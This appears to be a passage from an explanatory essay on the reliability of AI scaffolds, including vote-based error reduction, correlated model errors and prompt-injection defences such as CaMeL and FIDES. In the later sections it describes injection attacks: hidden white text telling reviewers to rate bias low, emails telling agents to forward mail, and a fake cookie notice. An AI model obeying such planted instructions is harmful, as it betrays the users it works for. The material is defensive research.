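The exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of *n*, so no such *c* exists. OpenAI also supplied a Lean proof of a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis.

Xu (2026) reports in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* that Russell Impagliazzo, who proposed the hypothesis with Ramamohan Paturi in 1999, found the first text OpenAI sent completely unreadable. He and other experts prepared a clearer version before publication, and a working group plans a proof that people can read in full. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls such manuscripts "raw research data". The kernel could check the Lean version without the rewriting, which people needed in order to learn from the proof.

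The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in November is a more extreme example. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, produced it with the company's model Claude and released it as 17 million lines of Lean. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the code is almost unreadable and that Alpöge published no explanation in ordinary language. Yet a day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Their criteria were that the formal statement is right, the code compiles, the code proves that exact statement, and the proof is valid.

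Most of the checking was automatic. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the main theorems rely on only three standard axioms. Two independently written kernels also accepted the full proof, which guards against a bug in Lean's own kernel.

But a kernel can't check whether the formal statement matches the intended theorem. It will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem, so someone has to read the statement. Experts had already vetted the statement of the Riemann Hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. For the Exponential Time Hypothesis, Szeider examined the Lean statement and found that it correctly expressed the intended result, with the weaker bound (*OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*).

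Szeider also calculated that the algorithm that achieves the paper's main bound tries every setting unless the input has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses. No computer could store an input that large. The refutation is correct, but it would be a mistake to conclude from it that this algorithm would solve practical scheduling problems faster. A proof checker would not detect that mistake.

Checking statements also takes time when results arrive in bulk, though far less than reading every line of every proof. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examined 372 results that OpenAI had released earlier in October. Of these, 42 per cent had complete Lean certificates, but nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14.

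Few tasks have a checker like this, and even in mathematics it can be hard to put a simple fact into Lean. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) describes a proof that relies on the fact that computers can quickly combine strings of bits using a few basic operations. This was so obvious that an earlier post on the proof hadn't mentioned it, but it is very complicated to formalise. Models may soon remove much of this difficulty. The same post began by asking why one of OpenAI's results had no Lean proof, and OpenAI published one before the post appeared.

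The hospital has a different problem, because "moderate risk of bias" has no agreed formal definition. The committee could write one, for example by rating a trial as moderate if the drop-out rates differ by more than 5 percentage points and the report gives no reasons. In report 7, the rates were 14.6 and 5.8 per cent, so ordinary code could return "moderate". Instead of checking how a model had reached the rating, the pharmacist would check whether the rule captured what the committee meant by bias. This rule would give the same rating whether a trial had lost its frailest patients or its healthiest.

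## How errors combine over many calls

Suppose each of the hospital's hundred calls is right 99 per cent of the time, and a mistake in one call doesn't change the chance of a mistake in another. The chance that all hundred are right is then 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. In general, if each of *s* steps is right with probability *p*, the chance of a run without mistakes is *p*^*s*. For all hundred calls to be right in 99 per cent of runs, each call could fail only about once in 10,000 runs.

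The final answer is more reliable than this suggests, because a slightly wrong group size for report 7 may not change the committee's decision. In some tasks, though, a single mistake makes the result wrong, and researchers have used one such task to test how far a scaffold can reduce errors.

### A million steps without a mistake

The Towers of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With *D* disks, the shortest solution takes 2^*D* − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. A model that got each move right 99 per cent of the time would have one chance in about 10^4,577 of finishing without a mistake. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) reports that, in tests at Apple, reasoning models failed completely beyond about eight disks.

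*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a scaffold called MAKER that solved the 20-disk puzzle perfectly. Each call receives the previous move, the current position of every disk and a short rule for choosing the next move. It returns one move and the new positions, which the scaffold passes to the next call.

For every move, the scaffold repeats the same call several times and treats the answers as votes. It accepts an answer once it is *k* votes ahead of every other. To calculate how well this works, Meyerson and colleagues assume the worst case, in which all the wrong calls give the same wrong answer. Take any series of votes that ends with the right answer *k* ahead, and reverse every vote. The wrong answer now wins. The original series has *k* more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (*p*/(1 − *p*))^*k* times as likely as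 its reverse. It follows that

P(right answer wins) = *p*^*k* / (*p*^*k* + (1 − *p*)^*k*)

If *p* is 0.99 and *k* is 3, the odds in favour of the right answer are 99³ to 1, or 970,299 to 1. Voting reduces the error rate from one in a hundred to about one in a million and takes an average of 3.06 calls per step. All hundred of the hospital's steps would then be right 99.99 per cent of the time.

The required lead grows slowly as the task gets longer. For a 95 per cent chance of a perfect run at the same value of *p*, a lead of two is enough for a hundred steps and a lead of four for a million.

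Before counting answers, MAKER also discards any that are longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, including lists of positions that don't contain each of the 20 disks exactly once. About one in ten answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong, compared with about one in a thousand shorter ones. In one long answer, the model made an early mistake and then kept disputing its own reasoning until it reached the length limit.

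The model was gpt-4.1-mini, a small non-reasoning model from OpenAI. The first vote on each step used a temperature of 0, so the model always chose the most likely next token. Later votes used a temperature of 0.1, which adds a little randomness. Each step required a lead of three votes, so the run took at least 3.1 million calls.

Meyerson and colleagues chose the model by testing several on a sample of steps and estimating the cost of the full run:

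cost ≈ *c* × *s* × *k* / (*v* × (2*p* − 1))

Here *c* is the price of one call and *v* is the proportion of answers the scaffold keeps. The open-weight model gpt-oss-20B had the lowest estimate, but the researchers found OpenAI's service more reliable. Among the commercial models, gpt-4.1-mini saved thousands of dollars. Reasoning models with a higher price per call would have cost more in total even if they had never made a mistake.

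Voting is also the reason each call makes only one move. If a call made 500 moves and got each one right 99 per cent of the time, the whole answer would be right less than 1 per cent of the time, and the scaffold would take a very long time to collect matching votes.

### Where more votes stop helping

Meyerson and colleagues' main condition, stated informally, is that each step must be small enough that the model is likely to give the right answer and no wrong answer is more likely. They supplied the breakdown into steps and the strategy, so the experiment tested whether a model could carry out a plan, not devise one. In a smaller experiment, the model had to split multiplication problems by itself. With enough votes, it solved all the problems with two five-digit numbers and 95 per cent of those with two six-digit numbers.

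Every move in the puzzle also has one right answer, so code can compare answers exactly. Call 51 in the hospital is similar, because two correct calls will return the same group sizes. Code can also count votes for "moderate" from call 54, but it can't count votes for the reasons behind it, because their wording will probably differ each time.

If a wrong answer is more likely than the right one, voting makes the result worse. When *p* is 0.4 and there is only one possible wrong answer, a single call is right 40 per cent of the time. Requiring a lead of three votes reduces this to 23 per cent, and requiring a lead of ten reduces it to 2 per cent.

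Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found this problem in a much shorter puzzle. In Checkers Jumping, the player must swap equal groups of red and blue pieces that start at opposite ends of a row, with one empty square between them. With one move per call and MAKER's voting rule, OpenAI's o4-mini solved 76 per cent of puzzles with 11 pieces on each side, 16 per cent with 12 and none with 13, although the longest of these takes only 195 moves.

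The model made most moves almost perfectly but got a few wrong more than half the time. For example, when it had to copy a long run of identical red pieces, it often left one out. A model can therefore have a high average accuracy and still be certain to fail, because the formula depends on *p* at each step.

Pushkin and Abbé's remedy was to have calls predict eight moves ahead whenever the votes disagreed, and to pool predictions that started from different positions. With 13 pieces on each side, this raised o4-mini's success rate from zero to 76 per cent but used nearly five times as many tokens as ordinary voting. It also gives each call a larger piece of the task, which a readable scaffold is designed to avoid.

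### When one mistake leads to another

Mistakes can also depend on earlier mistakes. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), a study of agents on programming, computer-use and scientific tasks, reports that one wrong step makes the next 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong. Errors then cluster, so at the same average error rate slightly more runs have no mistakes, but the runs that fail contain more of them. If the average error rate is still 1 per cent and a mistake makes the next step 12 times more likely to be wrong, a hundred steps are all correct about 40 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent if errors were independent.

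A mistake in one of the hospital's calls can affect fewer later calls than it could if the calls formed one long chain. If call 51 returns a wrong group size, the error can affect the check in call 55, the record for report 7 and the four calls that combine the records, but not what the model extracts from report 8.

A later call can't catch such a mistake without the source material, and may miss it even with the evidence available. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analyses the full records of 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems. Half of the original faults had appeared by the time a run was 18 per cent complete. In 72 per cent of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure occurred, and in 88 per cent of those runs no agent acted on it.

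### Programs that fail together

Voting also depends on the voters being independent of each other. In a common-cause failure, several components fail together for the same reason, so having spares doesn't help. Engineers knew this problem from hardware long before language models. One aircraft crashed because the same vibration affected all three parts of a system built in triplicate for safety.

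*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written software avoids the problem. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to analyse radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. After passing 200 acceptance tests, all the programs ran on the same million random cases.

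Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected if failures were independent. Eight programs failed together on two of those cases.

The programmers had made some of the same mistakes. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. The most experienced real-time programmer also made several mistakes that others had made. Knight and Leveson concluded that voting may be less reliable than predicted by a calculation that assumes independence, but not that it is useless.

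In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the acceptance tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 of the million cases, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many had the same geometrical error, calculating the circle through three points when the task needed the smallest circle that contains them.

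Ron and colleagues then took a majority vote within every possible group of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, which they present as strong evidence that the method is useful. However, much of the single-program average comes from one program that failed 10,469 times. The other 47 averaged about 173 failures without voting.

About 68 per cent of the groups never failed. The rest failed 416 times on average, and none failed more than 419 times. This split came from a shared fault. Voting almost eliminated the mistakes that only one program made, but whenever two programs in a group had the shared fault, they outvoted the third.

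### How often models make the same mistake

Language models share much of their training data, so even models from different companies are likely to make some of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On a second set, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

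The overlap was larger in a test on Colombian law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent. The best single model was more accurate than the vote, at 90.5 per cent.

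The same problem affects forecasts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.77, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together exactly. For human forecasters, the correlation is typically between 0.1 and 0.3.

These figures don't show whether the models share a weakness or the questions would mislead almost anyone. Majority voting gives the wrong answer in either case.

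The hospital uses one model for everything, which is probably worse than using several. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 models write programs for 224 problems and combined the programs by majority vote. Voting among five programs raised the proportion that worked perfectly from 88 to 91 per cent, which was 44 per cent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved only 24 per cent of the possible improvement.

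Nogueira and colleagues found that programs failed on nearly the same tests whether the prompt asked for a direct answer, step-by-step reasoning or an unconventional solution. This counts against Meyerson and colleagues' suggestion that rewording prompts could make errors less alike. But Nogueira and colleagues didn't test simple paraphrases, which might still help when a mistake comes from how the prompt happened to be worded.

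It is less clear whether stronger models will share fewer errors. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models were more likely to choose the same wrong answer. In Nogueira and colleagues' programs, stronger models' failures overlapped less with other models' failures, though repeated attempts by one model still failed together. The two studies measured different things, and neither gives a reason to expect that a better model will make the hospital's votes independent.

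Shared errors also make a second model less reliable as a checker. Kim and colleagues used some models to grade others and found that a grader marked wrong answers as correct when it had made the same mistakes. Graders therefore overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. Call 55 has this weakness because it uses the same model as the calls it checks.

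### What voting leaves behind

Let *e* be the error rate of a single call and *β* the share of its errors that every voter would make. Voting can remove the other errors, but the shared ones remain, so however many votes the scaffold takes,

P(all *s* steps right) ≤ (1 − *βe*)^*s*

If *e* is 1 per cent and *β* is 5 per cent, each step still fails once in 2,000 times, and taking a thousand votes per step instead of a few would not lower that rate. The chance that all hundred steps are right is at most 0.9995^100, or 95.1 per cent, so the hospital's review would contain a mistake about 5 per cent of the time.

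| Share of errors common to all voters | Best chance that 100 steps are all right | Mistakes to expect in 1,048,575 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0 |
| 1% | 99.0% | 105 |
| 5% | 95.1% | 524 |
| 20% | 81.9% | 2,097 |
| All | 36.6% | 10,486 |

MAKER made no mistakes in 1,048,575 steps, so errors common to all its voters probably occurred fewer than three times per million steps. Some errors were still related. If they had been independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on only one or two steps. When the researchers accepted long answers and repaired bad formatting, both votes were wrong much more often than that. Discarding those answers removed some of the excess.

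Step 10,241 needed 18 votes. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, but some calls read the first disk in a list as the top one, and these calls all chose the same illegal move. Two of them wrote down different positions after the move, so they counted as votes for different answers. The right answer won, and further samples confirmed its lead, but Meyerson and colleagues warn that a single step like this could cause failure in a long task.

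In the hospital example, a shared error can also affect several reports at once. In call 99, at least three of the seven results that favour 5 mg would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. If each of the seven has an independent 1 per cent chance of being wrong, this happens about once in 29,000 reviews. But if the model makes the same error about what "serious fall" means in every report once in 2,000 reviews, that error would be about 15 times more likely to overturn the majority than the independent errors combined.

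The scaffold can therefore reduce some errors to almost nothing while it faithfully repeats others.

| Mistake | Effect of repeating the call | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Call 51 occasionally swaps the two dose groups | Voting almost eliminates it | More votes |
| The model usually misreads a particular layout of table | The same mistake wins the vote | A different model, if it reads the layout correctly |
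| The instruction doesn't say whether to count patients assigned to a dose or patients who took it | Most calls may settle on the same wrong reading | A clearer instruction |
| No call asks whether drop-outs explain the falls | Every vote leaves the question out | A person who notices the gap |
| The trial report itself contains a wrong figure | Every call copies it | Another source |

Disagreement between votes is useful even when voting can't settle the answer. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that ran two separately written programs and turned the signals red if their results differed. The hospital could similarly send call 51 to the pharmacist whenever its votes were split. Unanimous votes are harder to interpret, because a model that misreads a table the same way every time will also vote unanimously.

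To tell the two apart, the committee needs reports for which the pharmacist has already worked out the answers. It could run each kind of call many times on those reports and look for wrong answers that recur. This would expose common shared errors but not very rare ones. To be 95 per cent confident that the voters fail together less than once in 10,000 steps, the committee would need about 30,000 representative test steps with no shared failures. The acceptable failure rate for life-critical software is far lower, and Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* concluded that no experiment could justify assuming that separately written programs of this kind fail independently.

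## Limits that the surrounding code can enforce

Some limits hold however often the model is wrong. Call 54 has no tools and receives only pages from report 7, so it can't open report 8 or send an email. A programmer can confirm this for the committee by reading the code, without 30,000 test runs.

Such limits matter most when an outsider tries to misuse the system. In a prompt injection attack, the attacker hides instructions in data that a model will read. For example, a trial report could contain an instruction in white text for AI reviewers to rate the risk of bias as low. A model receives instructions and data as the same kind of text. Florian Tramèr, a computer scientist at ETH Zürich, says in Schmidt Sciences' *How to Stop an AI Agent From Being Fooled* that models are "still very, very far from being reliable" at telling them apart.

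### One email request through CaMeL

In March 2025, Tramèr, Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published a defence called CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. It develops an idea from the programmer Simon Willison, who proposed that a privileged model direct the work while a quarantined model reads untrusted content. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe CaMeL's three parts:

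- The planning model sees the user's request and a description of the available tools, and writes a short program. It never sees what the tools return.
- The quarantined model reads the returned data and answers questions about it, but has no tools.
- The interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. It records where each value came from and applies rules before every action.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give a typical request: summarise my recent emails about Project X and send the summary to my manager. One of the emails comes from an attacker and tells the agent to forward the top email in the mailbox to an outside address. If the user supplies her manager's address, CaMeL's program might look like this:

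```
emails  = search_emails("Project X")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise the progress", emails)
send_email(to = manager_address, body = summary)
```

The planning model writes these lines before any part of the system opens an email. When the interpreter runs the first line, it labels the emails untrusted and records who may read each one. The quarantined model then reads all the emails, including the attacker's. The attacker's email may fool it, but it can only return text, and the interpreter gives that text the same labels as the emails.

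Before the last line runs, the interpreter can check two rules. The first is that the recipient's address comes from a trusted source, which it does, because the user supplied it. The second is that the recipient may read everything that went into the message. If A, B and C may read one email and B, C and D another, then a summary of both is open only to

{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

The interpreter blocks the message if the manager is A and lets it through if she is B. The attacker's instruction fails in either case, because the program has no line that forwards the top email and no email can add one. Under this property, called control-flow integrity, untrusted data can determine which branch of the plan runs but can't create a new branch.

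The guarantee requires trust in the interpreter but not in either model. Peters-Gill and colleagues report a flaw that other researchers found in it. A program might set a value to "no" and change it to "yes" only if an email contains a certain word. If the word is missing, the interpreter may still label "no" as trusted, although whoever wrote the email determined it. Programmers can find and repair a fault like this by studying the code, which they can't yet do for a fault inside a model.

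### How many tasks the protection costs

*AgentDojo* (2024), the usual test for such defences, has 97 tasks and 70 tools in simulated office, chat, banking and travel software. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) credits CaMeL with stopping nearly all attacks on this test while "maintaining comparable task performance". Independent tests have found a much larger loss of performance. In *Kairos* (2026), CaMeL solved 40.4 per cent of the tasks when there were no attacks, while two undefended agents solved 82.7 and 87.0 per cent. In *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL solved only 29 of the 97 tasks, though none of 629 attacks succeeded.

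Some of this loss comes from how the testers set CaMeL up. *MetaPermit* (2026) ran CaMeL with a model it wasn't tuned for, and the model often wrote a valid program that left out a necessary step. Much of the apparent protection came from runs that never finished the user's task. The planning model also has to know the format of each tool's output in advance, because it writes the code before seeing any output. Peters-Gill and colleagues added descriptions of these formats and tested five models on industrial maintenance tasks. CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

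CaMeL also uses more tokens. With GPT-4o, the median AgentDojo task took 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as it did without a defence, according to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025).

Better planning can't help when the plan can't be written in advance. A shopping site might require a login before payment, and an agent with a fixed program can't add that step. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require a change of plan, and they wrote 60 tasks that all do. Three commercial models with no defence solved 52 to 60 per cent of these 60 tasks, and CaMeL solved none.

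A hospital may still need such a strict defence, even though Peters-Gill and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in their security tests without one. They warn against relying on this result, because a large public contest found successful attacks on every leading model it included. CaMeL's guarantee about actions also covers attacks nobody has invented yet.

### Letting the plan change

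Microsoft's FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues, chooses its actions one at a time. When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES stores the data under a name and shows the planning model only the name. If the next action depends on the contents, the planning model can have an isolated model read them and answer in a fixed form. For example, to decide whether to create a calendar event, the planning model needs only a yes or no on whether an email contains a meeting request. A rule can permit this because one bit is too little to carry an attacker's instructions.

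Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo without these fixed-form answers. With its rules switched off, 21 attacks succeeded against FIDES, compared with 152 against a basic agent. No attacks succeeded when the rules were on. With the rules on and using GPT-4o, FIDES solved an average of 50 per cent of the tasks across the four environments. The basic agent solved 42 per cent under the same rules and 84 per cent without them.

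In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) applied the fixed plan to agents that work by looking at a screen and clicking. Their planning model has to prepare for every screen that might appear, so an average plan contained about 40 branches, compared with fewer than four on AgentDojo. On 109 tasks that an undefended Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent had solved, the protected version succeeded 28 per cent of the time at the first attempt. It solved 57 per cent at least once in five attempts, but a user would need some way to tell which attempt had worked. The protected version used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. A version based on FIDES used 29.6 times as many, because it sent the planning model the whole history at every step.

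The researchers also showed that an attacker can still exploit a fixed plan. Many plans include a step that closes a cookie notice if one appears. They put a fake notice inside an advertisement, and the agent clicked it and went to the attacker's site. Every action was in the plan, but the agent took that branch because of false data. Having a second model check the screen didn't reliably prevent this.

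Guarantees can also fail when protected agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues linked three agents, each running CaMeL, and asked them to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The database contained a hidden instruction to email the data to an outsider. The coordinating agent pasted the summary, with the instruction in it, into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent's planning model treated the whole request as trusted and added the email to its program. Their remedy is to send instructions and data separately, so that this planning model never sees the data. On their benchmark, 12.9 per cent of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent when each agent had its own protection, and none with the remedy.

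*SPA* (2026) applies planning in advance to agents that continue across several requests. Other designs recover more of the lost tasks by using a model to judge changes as they arise. Li and colleagues also tested DRIFT, which checks departures from its first plan. It solved 30 to 37 per cent of their tasks with the three commercial models, though 1 to 3 per cent of attacks succeeded. Kairos solved 84.6 per cent of AgentDojo's tasks and let through 1.3 per cent of attacks, compared with 0.4 per cent for CaMeL in the same test. Kairos consults a language model as an "oracle", so its code alone doesn't show what it will block.

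### A simple monitor for a complex controller

Aircraft engineers also use code to limit controllers they can't verify. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out while turning an F-16 over Arizona, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected that it was about to crash, levelled the wings and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this case to introduce run-time assurance, in which a monitor can override a controller that nobody has fully verified. The controller can be a person, as it was here, or a neural network.

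The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, and the aviation standard ASTM F3269 sets out how to use run-time assurance in aircraft. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the Simplex rule, which in words is:

- If the proposed action leads to a state in *S*, carry it out.
- Otherwise, carry out the fallback action.

*S* is the set of states from which the fallback can keep the system safe from then on. Engineers must verify the monitor and the fallback, but they don't have to repeat that work when they replace the main controller. This would suit a hospital that changes its model every few months.

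The difficult part is defining *S*. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. It hasn't hit anything, but no driver could stop it. If *v* is the car's speed, *a* its strongest braking and *d* the distance to the wall, the car is safe only if

*v*² / (2*a*) ≤ *d*

A car travelling at 20 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 8 metres per second every second, needs 25 metres to stop. A monitor that starts braking 24 metres from an obstacle is too late. The engineers must therefore know what counts as harm, have a fallback that avoids it, and be able to measure the car's state in time. They must also predict the car's motion correctly, since the same brakes slow it less on ice.

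*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design that checks the fallback controller's commands as it runs instead of verifying the controller beforehand. In simulations, neural networks controlling groups of F-16s sometimes issued unsafe commands, but the checks provably prevented collisions. Other methods adjust the main controller's commands instead of switching to a fallback. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) finds that these methods tend to need more computation during operation or to be harder to verify.

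Even a correct monitor may check only part of what matters. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that most runtime assurance work covers dangers such as collisions and leaving the road. A command can pass those checks and still prevent the vehicle from finishing its journey. The paper adds checks for this. This is possible because requirements about checkpoints and remaining budget can also be written as rules.

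### Rules for a dose recommendation

The hospital already has the main protection that CaMeL provides, because its list of a hundred calls is fixed and no text in a trial report can add a call or an action. The committee could write further rules, but each would leave a question unanswered.

| What the code can enforce | What remains open |
|---|---|
| Call 54 receives only pages from report 7 | Whether its rating is fair |
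| Every statement in the final answer cites a record | Whether the record supports the statement |
| The recommended dose is 5 mg or 10 mg | Which dose is better for these patients |
| No call can change a prescription | Whether the committee should accept the advice |

Suppose report 7 contains the white text about bias and the model follows it in call 54. The call returns "low", one of the three permitted ratings, so the code accepts it and passes it to call 99. Costa and colleagues describe the same weakness in their email example, where an attacker could make the isolated model produce an empty summary. For such cases, they suggest a stricter rule that requires the message's content to come from trusted sources as well.

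If the hospital treats the reports as untrusted, a rule that blocks answers based on untrusted text would block every answer, because they all have to draw on the reports. The committee could declare reports from reputable journals trusted, but that label would show only where a figure came from. The figure could still be wrong, or the model could misread it. In mathematics, a proof checker can test the answer itself, but no such program exists for a claim like "5 mg is the better dose".

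Run-time assurance has a similar difficulty, because neither dose is a safe fallback. Staying on 10 mg could cause falls if the drug lowers a patient's blood pressure too far, and cutting to 5 mg could leave the pressure too high. The scaffold could withhold its advice and refer the question to the pharmacist, but patients would stay on 10 mg in the meantime. The monitor would also have to recognise bad advice before anyone acted on it. This is harder than monitoring an aircraft's altitude, which instruments show continuously, because the harm from a wrong dose may not appear until months later, when a patient falls or has a stroke.

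## Behaviour that appears only across calls

A program or a pharmacist can approve all hundred outputs one at a time and still miss a fault in the review as a whole. Suppose call 54 rates the risk of bias in report 7 as moderate and notes that 31 patients left without explanation. Call 56 copies only the rating into the one-page record. Call 99 correctly reports that seven of nine trials had fewer serious falls on 5 mg, and call 100 writes that most trials favour the lower dose. Each output fairly summarises its input, but the doubt about report 7 has been lost, and no single call contained both that doubt and the final wording.

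In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh give an invented example. An employee tells her company's support chatbot that she feels overwhelmed. A database adds her recent messages about deadlines and late nights, another service classifies the case as a mental health crisis, and a language model writes a response to the crisis. The process ends in a formal report, although she was only briefly stressed. Neumann and Singh argue that auditors who examine components separately overlook how the effects combine. Someone can exploit the same gap by dividing a harmful task into subtasks that each look harmless.

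### One model in three scaffolds

Most safety tests put questions to a model directly. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether the scores hold when the same model answers through a scaffold. The study scored 60,112 answers from six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Llama 4, to questions on social bias, truthfulness, which requests to refuse, and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user thinks.

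| Set-up | How it works | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | One call answers the question | 75.9% |
| ReAct | One agent alternates between reasoning and simple tools, such as a calculator | 75.1% |
| Critic | The model answers, the same model criticises the answer under a different prompt, and the first may revise it once | 75.0% |
| Map-reduce | The model splits the question, separate calls answer the parts, and a last call combines them | 68.6% |

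The ReAct and critic scaffolds scored within two points of the direct score, a margin Gringras had set in advance. Map-reduce, the closest of the three to the hospital's design, lowered the score by 7.3 points, or about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

Most of the questions were multiple choice, and much of the loss occurred because the model usually left out the options when it wrote the subtasks. The middle calls therefore answered an open question, and the last call had to turn their answers into one of the options. In 150 map-reduce runs where Gringras recorded what each call received, half of the original questions contained options, but only 8 of the 423 prompts to the middle calls did.

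Restoring the options helped some models more than others. On 200 questions, Opus 4.6 gave 189 safe answers directly, 157 through map-reduce and 186 through map-reduce with the options restored. The figures were 176, 146 and 158 for GPT-5.2, and 158, 143 and 143 for Llama 4. Restoring the options also changed the prompts in other ways, so the study can't show what caused the rest of the loss.

Switching the same questions between multiple choice and open answers moved most of the safety scores by 5 to 20 points even without splitting anything, so the 7.3-point drop does not prove that the models' values changed. A hospital using this scaffold would still get the worse answers, but it could find the cause by reading the prompts, which is an argument for keeping them readable. Reading only the final answers would be less useful, because 92 per cent of the wrong ones were stated confidently.

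The averages also hid changes in opposite directions. In the bias test, some passages contain the answer to the question, and for the others the correct response is that the answer can't be determined. Adding a critic raised accuracy on the unanswerable questions from 96.8 to 98.6 per cent but lowered it on the answerable ones from 84.9 to 67.9 per cent. A critic in the hospital's scaffold might similarly catch a few unsupported claims but also lead the model to drop findings that the trials clearly support.

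On the sycophancy test, map-reduce lowered Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, while the average across all the models barely changed. No one could have predicted this from a model's direct score or a scaffold's average effect. Gringras concludes that each combination of model and scaffold needs its own test. These scaffolds were much simpler than a hundred-call review, so the committee would have to test its own review rather than rely on these figures.

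### When nobody checks the whole

In map-reduce, the middle calls lacked information, but a team of agents can also have the information and not act on it. *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues) reported that agents trained to behave well individually can still behave badly as a group. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) investigated why.

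One of their tasks was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program should catch at least 95 per cent of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500. If the program treats *n* of the 100 test patients, it stays within budget only when

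4,000*n* + 500(100 − *n*) ≤ 100,000

which allows 14 patients. But 28 of the 100 have sepsis, so a program that keeps to the budget misses at least half of them. The builders have to choose, and the share of cases caught shows how they chose.

Srinivasan and colleagues gave the task either to one agent or to a team of a project manager and eight programmers, all running the same model. Each programmer wrote one part and couldn't message the others. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's programs caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, and the other four had gaps of 12 to 17. A good result on one task is therefore a poor predictor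 of the result on another.

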